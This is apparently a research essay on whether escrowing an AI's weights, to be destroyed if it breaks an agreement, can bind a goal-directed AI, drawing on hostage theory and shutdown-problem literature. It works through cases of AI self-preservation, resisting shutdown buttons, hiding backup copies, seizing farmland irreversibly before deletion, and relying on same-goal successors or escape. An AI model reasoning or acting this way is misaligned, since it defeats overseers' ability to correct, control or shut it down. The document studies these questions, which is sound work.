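# Would a goal-directed AI count the loss of its own weights as a hostage giver must?

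## How a hostage binds the one who gives it

An AI system might one day make an agreement and, as security for its promise, hand over its own weights for the other side to destroy if the AI cheats. This security binds the AI only if it would count that destruction as a loss. Most people do not want to die, but a capable AI may not share that aversion. Developers could build, deliberately or by accident, an AI that cares only about how things go in the world and does not value survival for its own sake. To such an AI, the destruction of its weights might be a disaster, or it might matter very little, especially if a successor with the same goals were ready to carry on.

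The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the program that runs them, they make up the model. They are stored in ordinary files, which an engineer can copy, move or erase. Once every copy is gone, nobody can run that model again.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes escrow as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets for two or more contracting parties. The paper has states in mind. The United States, for example, might deposit funds or computing power abroad and forfeit them if it broke a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. If weights were escrowed in the same way, the AI itself would be the giver, the party that pledges the hostage. A third party would hold the weights, destroy them if the AI broke the agreement, and otherwise return them or keep them safe.

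This arrangement is hypothetical, but similar ones have been described. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, along with assurance contracts and legal contracts, among the devices that can enforce commitments. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, the AI's pay is held in escrow. Humans earmark a donation to a foundation meant to further the AI's interests, and expect to keep most of it invested until they can judge whether the AI cooperated. An AI that cheated under that scheme would miss out on a gain, whereas one with its weights in escrow would lose something it already had.

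Whether a goal-directed AI would care about losing its weights depends on the difference between final goals and instrumental value. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value when it is worth having only because it helps bring about something else. For example, someone who buys a train ticket only to get to a concert has no use for it if the concert is cancelled. Self-regarding preferences are final goals about the agent itself, such as surviving or having certain experiences. World-directed goals are final goals about how the world turns out that do not mention the agent. To an AI with only world-directed goals, its weights have only instrumental value.

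### Promises with no court behind them

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that when an agreement leaves an incentive to cheat, a party needs some way to make a binding promise, and that such a way can be hard to find. He observed that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, because a corporation without it would have trouble borrowing money. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Neither can make the promise binding unless the prisoner confesses to something that would expose him to blackmail, or commits a crime in front of the kidnapper. The secret then serves as a hostage. Schelling added in a footnote that people in an earlier age exchanged actual hostages.

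Two peoples of Gaul exchanged hostages in 58 BC. According to *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*, the Helvetii gave hostages to guarantee that they would not harm the territory of the Sequani, and the Sequani gave hostages to guarantee the Helvetii a peaceful passage. The two peoples had no common authority to complain to.

AI systems could be in a similar position, with no court able to compel them or with courts too slow to matter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through. It also warns that the ability to commit can backfire, because an AI that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat, which makes extortion possible.

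A commercial example shows most clearly why the security should be a hostage when a sum of money would be simpler. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman imagines a buyer who agrees to take a hundred bushels of rice in a month's time at ten dollars a bushel. Before the month is out, the seller could gain $200 by breaking the agreement if someone offered him twelve dollars a bushel, and the buyer could gain the same amount if someone offered her rice at eight. The other party would be left with a problem, because a new deal takes time to arrange and rice left in the open is likely to spoil.

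A deposit gives the party who pays it a reason to honor the deal, but it gives the party who holds it a reason to cheat. If the buyer pays $300 in advance (the figure is invented), she will no longer walk away to save $200, but the seller can now keep the $300, fail to deliver, and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays the deposit instead, the buyer is tempted to keep it. The deposit adds as much to the holder's incentive to cheat as to the payer's incentive to be honest, because the money is worth the same to both.

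In Friedman's remedy, the buyer sends her eldest son to stay with the seller until she has accepted the rice and paid for it. The seller gains nothing by keeping the boy, so his incentives don't change, but the buyer now has a strong reason to show up and pay.

Friedman takes his other case from Norse myth, as Snorri Sturluson told it in the *Prose Edda*. The gods want to bind the wolf Fenrir. He has already broken two fetters and will try a third only if the gods guarantee to free him should he fail. No higher power can hold the gods to their word, and they do not intend to keep it. So Fenrir demands a hostage, and the god Tyr puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth. Fenrir gains nothing by biting if the gods keep their word, but if they break it, he can take Tyr's hand without making his own position any worse.

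Tyr's hand was a good hostage in every respect except that it wasn't valuable enough. The gods left the wolf Fenrir bound, and Tyr lost his hand, because keeping Fenrir bound was worth more to them than the hand. Friedman argues that Fenrir overestimated the hand's value to the gods, and that the English king who held John Marshal's son made the same mistake. It may also have mattered that the hand belonged to one god while all of them shared the gain.

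### The binding condition

The sociologist Werner Raub formally models this reasoning in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009). He starts with a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. The second player gains more by abusing it, so a first player who can see this withholds trust, and both end up worse off than if she had trusted him and he had honoured that trust. Raub then lets the second player post a hostage before the game begins, which he loses if and only if he abuses the trust. If the hostage is worth more to him than the extra gain from abuse, it is rational for both to cooperate.

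The gain from breach, G, is how much the giver's own goals benefit from breaking the agreement, before any penalty. The value of the hostage is the loss from forfeiture, L, which is how much worse those goals fare if the holder destroys the hostage than if the holder does not. If forfeiture is certain after a breach and impossible without one, the giver will keep its promise when L is greater than G.

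Real holders are less reliable. They can miss a breach, or lose their nerve, or destroy a hostage by accident or in bad faith. Suppose the chance of destruction is p₁ if the giver breaks the agreement and p₀ if it keeps it. Keeping the agreement then carries an expected loss of p₀ × L. Breaking it carries an expected loss of p₁ × L and brings in G. The giver does better by keeping its word when the difference between the two losses exceeds the gain, and if q stands for p₁ − p₀, the rise in the chance of destruction that a breach brings, the condition is

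q × L > G.

Suppose an AI's one final goal is the regrowth of forest, measured in units of a million hectares. It expects the world to end up with 80 more units of forest if its weights survive than if the holder destroys them, so L = 80. It has promised to leave a certain region alone, and breaking the promise would gain it 15 units, so G = 15. Because the holder watches closely, a breach would raise the chance of destruction by 0.9, so q = 0.9. The expected loss from a breach, q × L, is then 72 units, far more than the 15 it would gain, so the AI keeps its promise.

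It holds by a wide margin. L could drop to about 17 before a breach became the better choice. With L at 80, honesty would still be better even if the holder were so careless that a breach raised the risk by only a fifth. But the whole example depends on the figure of 80, which is stipulated. L has to be measured in units of the AI's own goal, not by what the weights cost to train or how much its makers would miss them. An observer who put L at 80 when the true figure was 8 would be repeating Fenrir's mistake.

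The split between p₀ and p₁ matters when the AI decides whether to give the hostage at all. In a fuller version of his model, Raub allows for an honest giver losing the hostage through bad luck, and finds that the hostage must then not be too valuable. Suppose that in the forest example p₁ is 0.95 and p₀ is 0.05. Even if the AI never cheats, putting its weights in escrow carries an expected loss of 4 units (0.05 × 80). If the agreement is worth 10 units to the AI, it still gains by accepting. If L were 300, the expected loss would be 15 units and the AI would do better to refuse. So a very high L can make an AI unwilling to give the promise, even though it makes the promise safest.

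### The holder and the weights

Friedman's seller had no use for the buyer's son, which was a large part of what made the boy a good hostage. The economist Oliver Williamson studied how hostages support trade in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and again in a 1985 book. Raub notes that Williamson distinguished a hostage's value to the giver from its value to the holder, and wrote of an "expropriation hazard", the danger that the holder will keep the hostage for itself. The ideal hostage is therefore something the giver values highly and no one else has any use for.

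Weights may be far from that ideal. A holder could run them, sell them, or study them to build a model of its own. *Proof of Retention*, a LessWrong post about preserving the weights of retired models, puts the cost of storing a multi-terabyte model for thirty years at about $10,000, well under 0.1% of the cost of training it. On those figures, the weights cost more than ten million dollars to produce. The holder therefore has some reason to announce a breach that never happened, which would raise p₀. A holder can also return the weights and keep a copy, which it couldn't do with a son or a hand.

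A hostage's value to the holder can help, because a lost hostage that passes to the injured party makes up for some of the damage. Raub reports that such compensation had a strong effect on trust and cooperation in laboratory experiments. But compensation requires the holder to keep the weights and use them, whereas the threat in an escrow of weights is to destroy them. Being put to work on somebody else's project might be better or worse for the forest AI than being erased, but it is a different penalty from the one in the agreement. Encryption might restore something like the position of the son, because a holder without the key could delete the weights but not run them.

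A valuable hostage also makes the holder's threat less believable. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, it no longer has a purpose, and both sides have an interest in finding a way out of it. Fenrir could bite without losing anything, but a holder that deletes a ten-million-dollar model after a breach loses something it could have used and recovers nothing that the breach took. If the AI expects the holder to hesitate, q falls, and the condition can fail however large L is.

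A 2016 edegan.com summary of Williamson's paper raises a similar doubt about hostages in general. It argues that the holder will carry out the threat if that is its best move when the time comes, and will otherwise return the hostage. The objection applies when the holder is free to choose. Raub avoids it by making forfeiture one of the rules of the game, and an escrow of weights could try to do the same by making deletion automatic. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat, and attaching the threat to acts that everyone can see.

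Even an automatic penalty can fail to prevent cheating. Schelling saw that breaking an agreement a little at a time works well against a punishment that comes only in one large size, and destroying a model is such a punishment. Few holders would erase an AI over any one of a series of trivial infringements. Patell and Guest also warn that a party strong enough to profit from breaking its promise may be strong enough to take the stake back by force. Their partial answer is that the holder might destroy the stake as soon as it noticed the breach, so the cheat would have to strike its victim and the holder at the same time. An AI skilled at breaking into computers would presumably try to do that.

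### When the giver is the hostage

In Friedman's cases the giver survives the loss of the hostage. The buyer who defaults on the rice loses a son and Tyr loses a hand, and both have to live with what they have done. The prospect of that is part of what might have held them back. When an AI pledges its own weights, the giver and the hostage are the same thing, so if the holder carries out the threat, no one is left to grieve or regret the bargain.

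The hostage can still deter an AI, because deterrence depends on what the giver expects when it chooses, and an AI can compare a future in which it exists with one in which it does not and prefer the first. A human being who stakes his own life is usually deterred mostly by fear of death. An AI with a purely world-directed goal has only its forecast of how much forest each future would contain. If the two amounts are far apart, L is large, and the AI has as good a reason to keep its word as any parent with a child in a foreign court. If they are close, the hostage gives it little reason to, because it has no fear of death to make up the difference.

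The forecast depends on whether any copy of the AI survives the destruction of the weights in escrow. From here on, this report assumes that none does, whether as a backup, a stolen file or a running instance. The assumption doesn't cover successors, which are different models. This is a lot to assume, since keeping a spare copy costs only a few hundred dollars a year, and an AI with one hidden copy would appear to be staking everything while risking almost nothing.

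The assumption also has to cover the copy doing the work, since an AI switched off in a vault can neither keep an agreement nor break one. Patell and Guest suggest an arrangement for computer chips that would carry over to AI. A country could house its chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and keep using them remotely. The stake could then stay in place indefinitely, whereas with a fixed return date the giver could wait until that date and then cheat. Similarly, an AI might run only on machines that the holder could wipe. Whether anyone could verify that no other copy existed is a serious practical problem, but granting the assumption gives the hostage its best chance, because an AI that would not mind losing its only copy would hardly mind losing one of several.

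## Why an AI might value its survival only as a means

An AI with no wish to live for its own sake could still have a good reason to avoid losing the only copy of its weights. The forest AI can't buy land or plant trees once its weights are gone. Many writers on AI safety rely on this idea when they predict that capable AI systems will resist shutdown. If they are right, escrowed weights could bind even an AI whose goals are purely world-directed, provided it still has enough to do toward those goals.

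### The argument and its hedge

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argues that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours in. The robot does whatever it expects will win the most chess games, and it cannot win any while it is off, so it prefers to stay on. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

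In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He notes that people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI with a world-directed goal would likewise have a reason to stay in existence without having a drive to. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant AI might have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal, and place no value on its own life for its own sake.

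His argument that such an AI would still try to survive goes like this:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, if the agent is still around later, it will be able to do things that make the goal more likely to come about.
3. So the agent has an instrumental reason to try to be around later.

Bostrom calls survival a "convergent" instrumental value because agents with very different final goals would all have this reason to want it. But he claims only that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about it "instrumentally to some degree".

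An AI that values its survival only slightly may still disable its off switch if it loses nothing by doing so. Using its weights as a hostage requires more, because L must outweigh G. Bostrom's argument is equally consistent with an L of 80 units of forest and an L of half a unit.

### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) makes the link between an agent's goals and its attitude to shutdown more exact. Thornley imagines an agent that shuts down if anyone presses a certain button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Its choice affects only how likely the button is to be pressed.

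Suppose the forest AI expects 100 units of forest if it keeps running and 20 if it shuts down, the same difference of 80 as before. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it. The AI could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. It expects 60 units if it leaves the button alone, 92 if it lowers the chance, and 28 if it raises it, so it will try to prevent a press.

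Thornley's proof doesn't need the agent to do sums like these. It needs only six assumptions about the agent's preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible futures with a probability for each:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other prospects are on offer.
- It looks at least one step ahead, predicts what would follow each of its options, and judges the options accordingly.
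- It doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind when probability shifts from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of the first and a correspondingly lower chance of the second.

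Because the agent looks ahead, it treats each option as having some chance of leaving it running and some chance of shutting it down. It chooses the option most likely to bring about the outcome it prefers. An agent that prefers to keep running will therefore always try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers to be shut down will always try to get it pressed.

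The forest AI might come to believe that it was doing harm, perhaps because frightened landowners were felling their trees before it could take them over. L would then be negative, and the destruction of its weights would give it an extra reason to break the agreement.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that an agent would rarely be indifferent between a short life and a long one. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts over either a short life or a long one. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. Its preferences are also complete, which means that between any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. So L will seldom be exactly zero, although the theorem doesn't establish how large it is.

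A third theorem is more relevant to the question of size. It shows that an agent with even a little patience will in some cases do worse by its goals now to influence the button later, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more. An AI that keeps its word in order to protect its weights makes a similar trade, because it gives up G now to lower the chance of deletion later.

Developers may not want an AI to care this much about shutdown. Thornley suggests training agents whose preferences are incomplete, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment along those lines. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, using rewards meant to leave them with no preference between runs of different lengths. The agents collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had, but showed no general tendency to extend that time,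 even when more time would have brought more coins.

Thorstad objects that agents with no preference about how long they run are less useful. They would also be very bad at giving hostages, because they wouldn't care that breaking an agreement meant running for less time than keeping it. As developers get better at building AIs that don't mind shutdown, those AIs can promise less by pledging their weights.

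Thorstad also argues that the theorem neglects what happens when people ask an agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that respects human preferences may want to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request also gives the AI evidence, since people who urgently want to shut it down may have seen that it is about to do something terrible.

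This objection is weaker when the AI has pledged its weights. A holder who deletes them after a breach carries out a penalty that both sides agreed to in advance, and the deletion needn't mean that the AI's work was doing any harm. Respect for human preferences would probably matter earlier, by making the AI reluctant to break its promise.

### How many goals favour survival?

Bostrom's argument depends on survival being useful for a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He represents each possible set of desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that better satisfy those desires. He then imagines picking one of these functions at random and works out what Sia would choose.

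In a single choice between two acts, Sia's desires are as likely to favour one as the other, because for every set of desires that favours the first act, an equally likely mirror-image set favours the second. If she survives only by choosing the first, she therefore has an even chance of choosing it. Gallow concludes that we should not give better than even odds to her making choices that promote her survival. He does find weaker tendencies, including tendencies to keep her present desires and to choose acts that leave her more choices later.

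The weak point is how Gallow picks Sia's desires at random. He assumes that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other, so she might love a world with 500 million hectares of forest and hate one with a single hectare more. An AI that wants forest wants it in a huge number of worlds that differ in every other way, and staying around to plant trees is useful because its desires follow that pattern. When commenters online criticised how he spreads probability over desires, Gallow asked what the right way would be. Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" doesn't settle that. But someone negotiating with a particular AI can set the problem aside, because they need to know what that AI wants, not what a random one would.

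In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025), another philosopher, gets a more favourable result by looking at what an agent can still do after its choice. A destroyed agent can't affect what happens next, so the chances of each outcome are fixed. An agent that survives could get roughly the same chances by doing nothing, and it usually has other options. Extra options can't make a rational agent's best choice worse and may make it better, so an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose survival. When survival widens its options in every direction, it will almost certainly choose survival, and will accept some loss or risk to do so.

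Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. Doing nothing isn't always the same as not existing, since people may react differently to an idle AI than to a deleted one. He also notes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, and that no ranking of options by power can predict what an agent will do in every case without some knowledge of its goals. For example, an agent that finds most futures almost ideal mainly wants the power to prevent the few bad ones, while one that finds most futures almost worthless wants the power to bring about the rare good one.

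An AI tempted to break a promise faces this kind of trade-off. If it keeps its word, it survives but loses whatever it would have gained by breaking it. Each choice therefore rules out something the other leaves open, so Tarsney's result on survival doesn't settle which is better.

Defenders of the convergence argument can also avoid the question of how to count goals. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if a goal requires an agent to operate for some length of time, shutting the agent down early must reduce how far it achieves the goal. This is true whatever proportion of possible goals have that requirement. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

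The reply covers fewer cases than it might seem to, because a world-directed goal requires the agent to keep operating only in some states of the world. Forests, for example, can grow without an AI, and in some places people only need to stop cutting them down.

### An AI with more than one goal

Thorstad raises a different difficulty, which is that survival may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for what people want. Whether the agent tries to survive therefore depends on all of its goals and how much weight it gives each. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he gives a human example. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

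Omohundro's framework already allows for conflicting goals. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), his account of a conference talk, describes a machine with the goals of playing both chess and checkers, which has to decide how much each matters. A utility function, which gives every outcome a single number, weighs the goals against one another. L is then how much survival changes the total. A defender can add that an agent with ten goals can pursue them only while it exists, so having more goals might well make L larger.

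Clark also replies that caring about people wouldn't by itself make an AI indifferent to shutdown. An AI that values human welfare has no reason to wipe humanity out, but it might still want to make people less likely to override it, since it could do that without hurting anyone.

Neither reply fully answers Thorstad, because both depend on some assumption about the AI's other goals. If an AI gives great weight to letting people switch it off, its survival may add very little to the total. But an AI with such scruples may also care about keeping its word, which makes G smaller too. It might have an L of 5 and a G of zero, and be trustworthy without a hostage. Escrowed weights are most useful with an AI that has few scruples and much left to do.

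Gallow points out that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. L measures the value of surviving, but the binding condition depends on whether survival is worth pursuing when that means giving up G. An AI could value its survival a good deal and still be unwilling to give up G for it.

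### When there is little left to do

For an AI with only world-directed goals, L can be no larger than the difference it still expects to make. That difference may be small even if the AI is very capable and wants its goal very badly.

Suppose the forest AI has already regrown 95 of a possible 100 units. If the new forest is safe without it, the AI loses at most 5 units when its weights are destroyed. If loggers would return as soon as it was gone, L could still be large, because the AI would lose much of what it had already gained. An AI that has finished its work values its weights only as a way to protect the result.

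The form of the goal matters too. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and the answer can change L a great deal. Suppose the world would have 60 units of forest without the AI and 100 with it. Survival is worth 40 units to an AI that wants as much forest as possible, but nothing to one that only wants at least 50, because the world would have that much anyway.

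Deadlines make a hostage lose value over time. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so she has no use for her survival after the delivery. Suppose the forest AI cares only about how much forest exists ten years from now, and that each year it runs adds 8 units, so L starts at 80. With G at 15 and q at 0.9, the AI will keep its promise as long as L is above about 17, which is a little more than two years' work. The hostage therefore gives it enough reason to keep its promise for nearly eight years. An agreement meant to last all ten would need some other security for the remaining time.

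Impatience has a similar effect even without a deadline. Suppose an AI adds the same 8 units of forest a year for ten years, but values a unit next year at half a unit today, a unit the year after at a quarter, and so on. The ten years of work are then worth only about 8 units to it now. If the breach would bring 15 units immediately, the AI will cheat, though a patient AI with the same abilities would not.

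An AI may also add little because others would do most of the work without it. Governments may already be restoring the forests, or a thousand other AIs may be pursuing the same goal. A successor that shared the AI's goals is an especially important case. An observer who sees that the forest AI is responsible for 80 units of planting can't conclude that L is 80, because others might have planted 70 of them in its absence, which would make L 10.

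### When the breach secures the goal

So far, L has been the same whether the AI keeps its promise or breaks it. That is reasonable when a breach is small compared with everything else the AI will do. But the holder destroys the weights after the breach, in a world the breach has already changed. An AI that is thinking of cheating therefore cares how useful its weights would be in that world.

Thornley's first theorem excludes this complication by design, since the agent's choice there changes only the probability of shutdown, whereas breaking an agreement usually changes much more than that.

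Suppose the AI has promised not to seize control of the world's farmland. If it keeps the promise, it expects 100 units of forest if it survives and 20 if the holder destroys its weights. If it breaks the promise, it can irreversibly turn the land over to forest. That would give 160 units if the AI survives and 158 if it doesn't, because almost all the work would be done before its weights were destroyed. The table compares this with the earlier breach worth 15 units, and with a seizure that would collapse without the AI to defend it.

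| What the AI does | Forest if its weights survive | Forest if the holder destroys them | L |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeps its promise | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Plants in the forbidden region | 115 | 35 | 80 |
| Seizes the farmland permanently | 160 | 158 | 2 |
| Seizes the farmland but must defend it | 160 | 15 | 145 |

The gain from seizing the farmland is 60 units. An observer who measured L before the breach would put it at 80. With q at 0.9, q × L is 72, which is more than the gain of 60, so the observer would expect the AI to keep its word.

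The AI would break the promise. Suppose, as before, that the chance of destruction is 0.95 after a breach and 0.05 otherwise. Keeping the promise gives an expected 96 units (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20), while seizing the land permanently gives 158.1 (0.05 × 160 + 0.95 × 158). Even if the holder destroys the weights as agreed, the AI will have achieved far more of its goal than if it had kept the promise.

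The binding condition therefore needs two values of L. Write Lₖ for the loss if the AI has kept its promise and L_b for the loss if it has broken it. The AI does better by keeping its word when

p₁ × L_b − p₀ × Lₖ > G.

If the two losses are equal, this reduces to the earlier condition, q × L > G. When the holder is completely reliable, so that p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 0, the AI only has to compare the world in which it has kept its promise and survives with the world in which it has broken its promise and is gone. In the example, it compares 100 units with 158.

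The AI's gain from a breach (G) and its loss if its weights are then destroyed (L_b) are often linked, because a breach that achieves more of the goal leaves less for the AI to do afterwards. The hostage therefore loses value as the temptation grows, so it deters minor breaches better than serious ones. It could stop the AI from planting in one forbidden region but not from taking all the farmland in the world.

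The breach only has to produce lasting results by the time the holder acts. If the AI needs a week to make its seizure of the land irreversible and the holder takes a month to confirm a breach, the weights will be nearly worthless to the AI when the holder deletes them. This is another reason for the speed that Patell and Guest recommend.

A large breach can also make the hostage more valuable. In the last row of the table, the AI seizes the farmland, but people would take it back and cut down more if the AI weren't there to stop them, so L_b rises to 145. Breaking the promise now has an expected value of about 22 units, against 96 for keeping it, so the AI stays honest even though it would gain as much from a successful seizure as before.

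If an AI values its survival only as a means, the threat of deletion can restrain it when its gains would not outlast it. If it seizes control and the holder deletes it before it can use that control, it has gained nothing by its own measure. The threat can therefore work even if, as Tarsney argues, agents with a real chance of near-absolute power may accept large costs or risks to get it. It fails if the AI can use its power to stop the deletion or to achieve lasting results first. It can also fail if the AI leaves behind something that will defend and continue its work.

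## Whether a successor with the same goals makes up the loss

Suppose the forest AI's developers are about to release a newer model, and the AI expects that model to want forest just as it does. If the holder deletes the old weights, the new model will keep planting, so the AI stands to lose far less than 80 units, and perhaps nothing. This is the most serious doubt about using weights as a hostage, because it applies even to a capable, patient AI with most of its work still ahead of it.

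An agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason to keep them from changing. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and it covers only final goals. The forest AI can switch from oak to birch whenever birch grows better, but it has a reason to stop anyone from making it care about something other than forest.

Bostrom thinks that for software agents, the motive to preserve their final goals is "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". Survival may seem more fundamental among humans, but he thinks that is because it is usually one of our final goals. An agent that can easily change hardware or copy itself exactly may have little reason to care about any one copy. Bostrom also imagines agents that swap memories, download skills and redesign their own minds, which would make bodies and personalities a poor way to tell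 them apart. He suggests that for some purposes it would be better to sort them by their final values into "teleological threads" (teleological means concerned with purposes). A thread lasts as long as something is still pursuing its goal.

On this view, the forest AI and a successor with the same goals belong to the same thread, and deleting the old weights doesn't end that thread. But Bostrom's examples are mostly of duplicates and of agents that rebuild themselves. A duplicate has the same goals and abilities as the original, whereas a successor comes from a different training run and may have different goals or be worse at the work.

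### The argument and its numbers

The case against the hostage goes like this:

1. The AI cares only about how the world turns out, and not about who makes it turn out that way.
2. If the holder destroys the AI's weights, a successor will probably exist and pursue the same outcomes.
3. The successor will achieve about as much as the old AI would have.
4. So destroying the old weights will cost the AI little, by the measure of its own goals.

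*Existential Indifference* (2026) gives an example of an AI that reasons this way. Its goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge, and it has spent five years learning about research programmes. Because it cares only about knowledge, it tells people where another system would do better, and supports a more capable successor if that would serve knowledge best. An AI attached to its own continuation might instead make itself look indispensable and hold back information that would help people replace it. The AI in the example might still resist a shutdown it thought was a mistake, but only for the sake of knowledge. Because it would accept a better replacement, it would be hard to hold it to a commitment by threatening its weights.

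In the forest example, let p be the chance that a successor exists and goes to work after the holder destroys the old weights. Let f be the share of the old AI's contribution that the successor replaces. The old AI would have added 80 units of forest, and on average the successor makes up 80 × pf of them, so

L = 80(1 − pf).

If p is 0.9 and f is 1, L is only 8. With q still at 0.9, the expected loss from a breach is 7.2 units, which is less than the 15 units the AI would gain, so it breaks its promise. If the successor could replace only half of the old AI's contribution, f would be 0.5 and L would be 44. The expected loss would then be 39.6 units, and the AI would keep its promise. The hostage no longer deters a breach once pf exceeds about 0.79.

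That threshold depends on how much the AI would gain from a breach. If a breach would bring 60 units instead of 15, pf has to exceed only about 0.17. Even a rather unlikely successor, or a rather poor one, would then be enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile.

Timing affects f as well. Suppose the old AI would have added 8 units a year for ten years, and the successor works at the same rate but starts late. If it starts a year after the deletion, f is 0.9 and the AI cheats. If it starts two years after, f is 0.8 and the AI keeps its promise, because the expected loss rises to about 20 units. A more capable successor could also raise f above 1. If deleting the old weights made that successor possible, L could be negative, and the AI would have a reason to want the penalty.

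A successor with the same goals also weakens the hostage in the earlier case where the AI had to defend the farmland it seized, because the successor could defend the land instead. If p is 0.9 and f is 1, seizing the land now has an expected value of about 146 units, compared with just under 100 for keeping the promise.

### What it means to share a goal

Two runners competing in a race both want to win, so in one sense they have the same goal. But neither helps the other, because each wants a different person to come first. Their goals have the same form but different content. Two runners on a relay team want the same team to win, so their goals have the same content, and each would be glad to see the other run well.

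The second premise holds only if the two AIs' goals have the same content. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, imagines an AI that makes paper clips and counts only the clips it makes itself toward its goal. It builds a more capable AI with a copy of that goal. The new AI also counts only its own clips, so it would do best by getting rid of the first AI and taking its resources. Salib adds that if both AIs counted every paper clip, whoever made it, whatever helped or hindered one AI's goal would do the same to the other's.

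If the forest AI wanted only the forest it planted itself, nothing a successor planted would count, so f would be zero and L would stay at 80. The same is true of two AIs that each want their own reward, the score a training process gives for good performance. A destroyed AI gets no more reward, and its successor has no reason to collect any on its behalf. Redwood Research therefore says that self-regarding preferences basically rule out later AIs happening to serve an earlier one's goals.

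The first premise excludes goals like these, but real AIs might still have them. Salib thinks they are the likely default, since training has to reward an AI for its own actions. If training rewarded an AI whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip, the AI would hardly learn anything.

That gives some reason to expect such goals, but it doesn't settle the matter. If the AI made every clip in its training environment, then "make clips myself" and "let there be clips" earn exactly the same reward, and the AI might learn either. Salib notes that many different goals can fit the same training. To know whether a successor would make up the AI's loss, we would have to find out whether the AI values clips made by others as much as its own.

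### Would training produce the same goal twice?

Even an AI with a purely world-directed goal needs some reason to think its successor will have the same one. Redwood Research says it's hard to know how likely two misaligned AIs (AIs with goals their developers didn't intend) are to share a goal. If many goals are compatible with doing well in training, and each AI gets one more or less at random, two AIs will rarely get the same one. Developers could make a match even less likely by changing the training data between models.

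A reader who commented on Redwood Research's post was sceptical of the random draw and asked for the reasoning behind it. The scepticism is fairly reasonable, because the first AI knows that training has produced its goal at least once, and its developers may well get a similar result if they use similar methods again. The strength of this evidence depends on where the goal came from. If the forest AI cares about forest because its developers rewarded it for years of work on land restoration, it can expect the next model to care too, but it probably can't expect the next model to share an unexplained preference for larches.

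Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, is more open to the idea that different AIs could have similar goals. He imagines two hypothetical models, GPT-6 and GPT-8. If GPT-6 cares about some data structure, and expects GPT-8 to care about it too because their architectures and training data are so alike, GPT-6 might help GPT-8 escape human control without any agreement between them. He expects the two models' values to be much closer to each other than to a given human's. But he also says that differences in training may strongly shape AIs' motives, and that their values might differ more than we are used to seeing among people.

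An AI has reason to side with its successor over humans if the successor's values are closer to its own, but it needs much more than that to risk its weights. If the old AI would produce 80 units of what it wants, its successor 20, and humans none, the successor is a better ally than humans but replaces only a quarter of the old AI's contribution. L is therefore at least 60, and the threat of losing its weights still deters the old AI.

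Measurements of current language models give the second premise some support. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared the preferences of many models pair by pair. It found that preferences were more similar among larger models than among smaller ones, and suggests that pretraining data may be the cause. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) followed the GPT, Qwen and Llama families over successive releases and found that the values it measured clustered more tightly in later models. The effect was strongest in the GPT family, where the trend ran from GPT-2 to GPT-5.

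Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant with a further round of training. The same study found that this training made the cluster of values tighter but also moved its centre, in different directions for different models. So two AIs that start from similar data could still end up with different goals if their later training differs.

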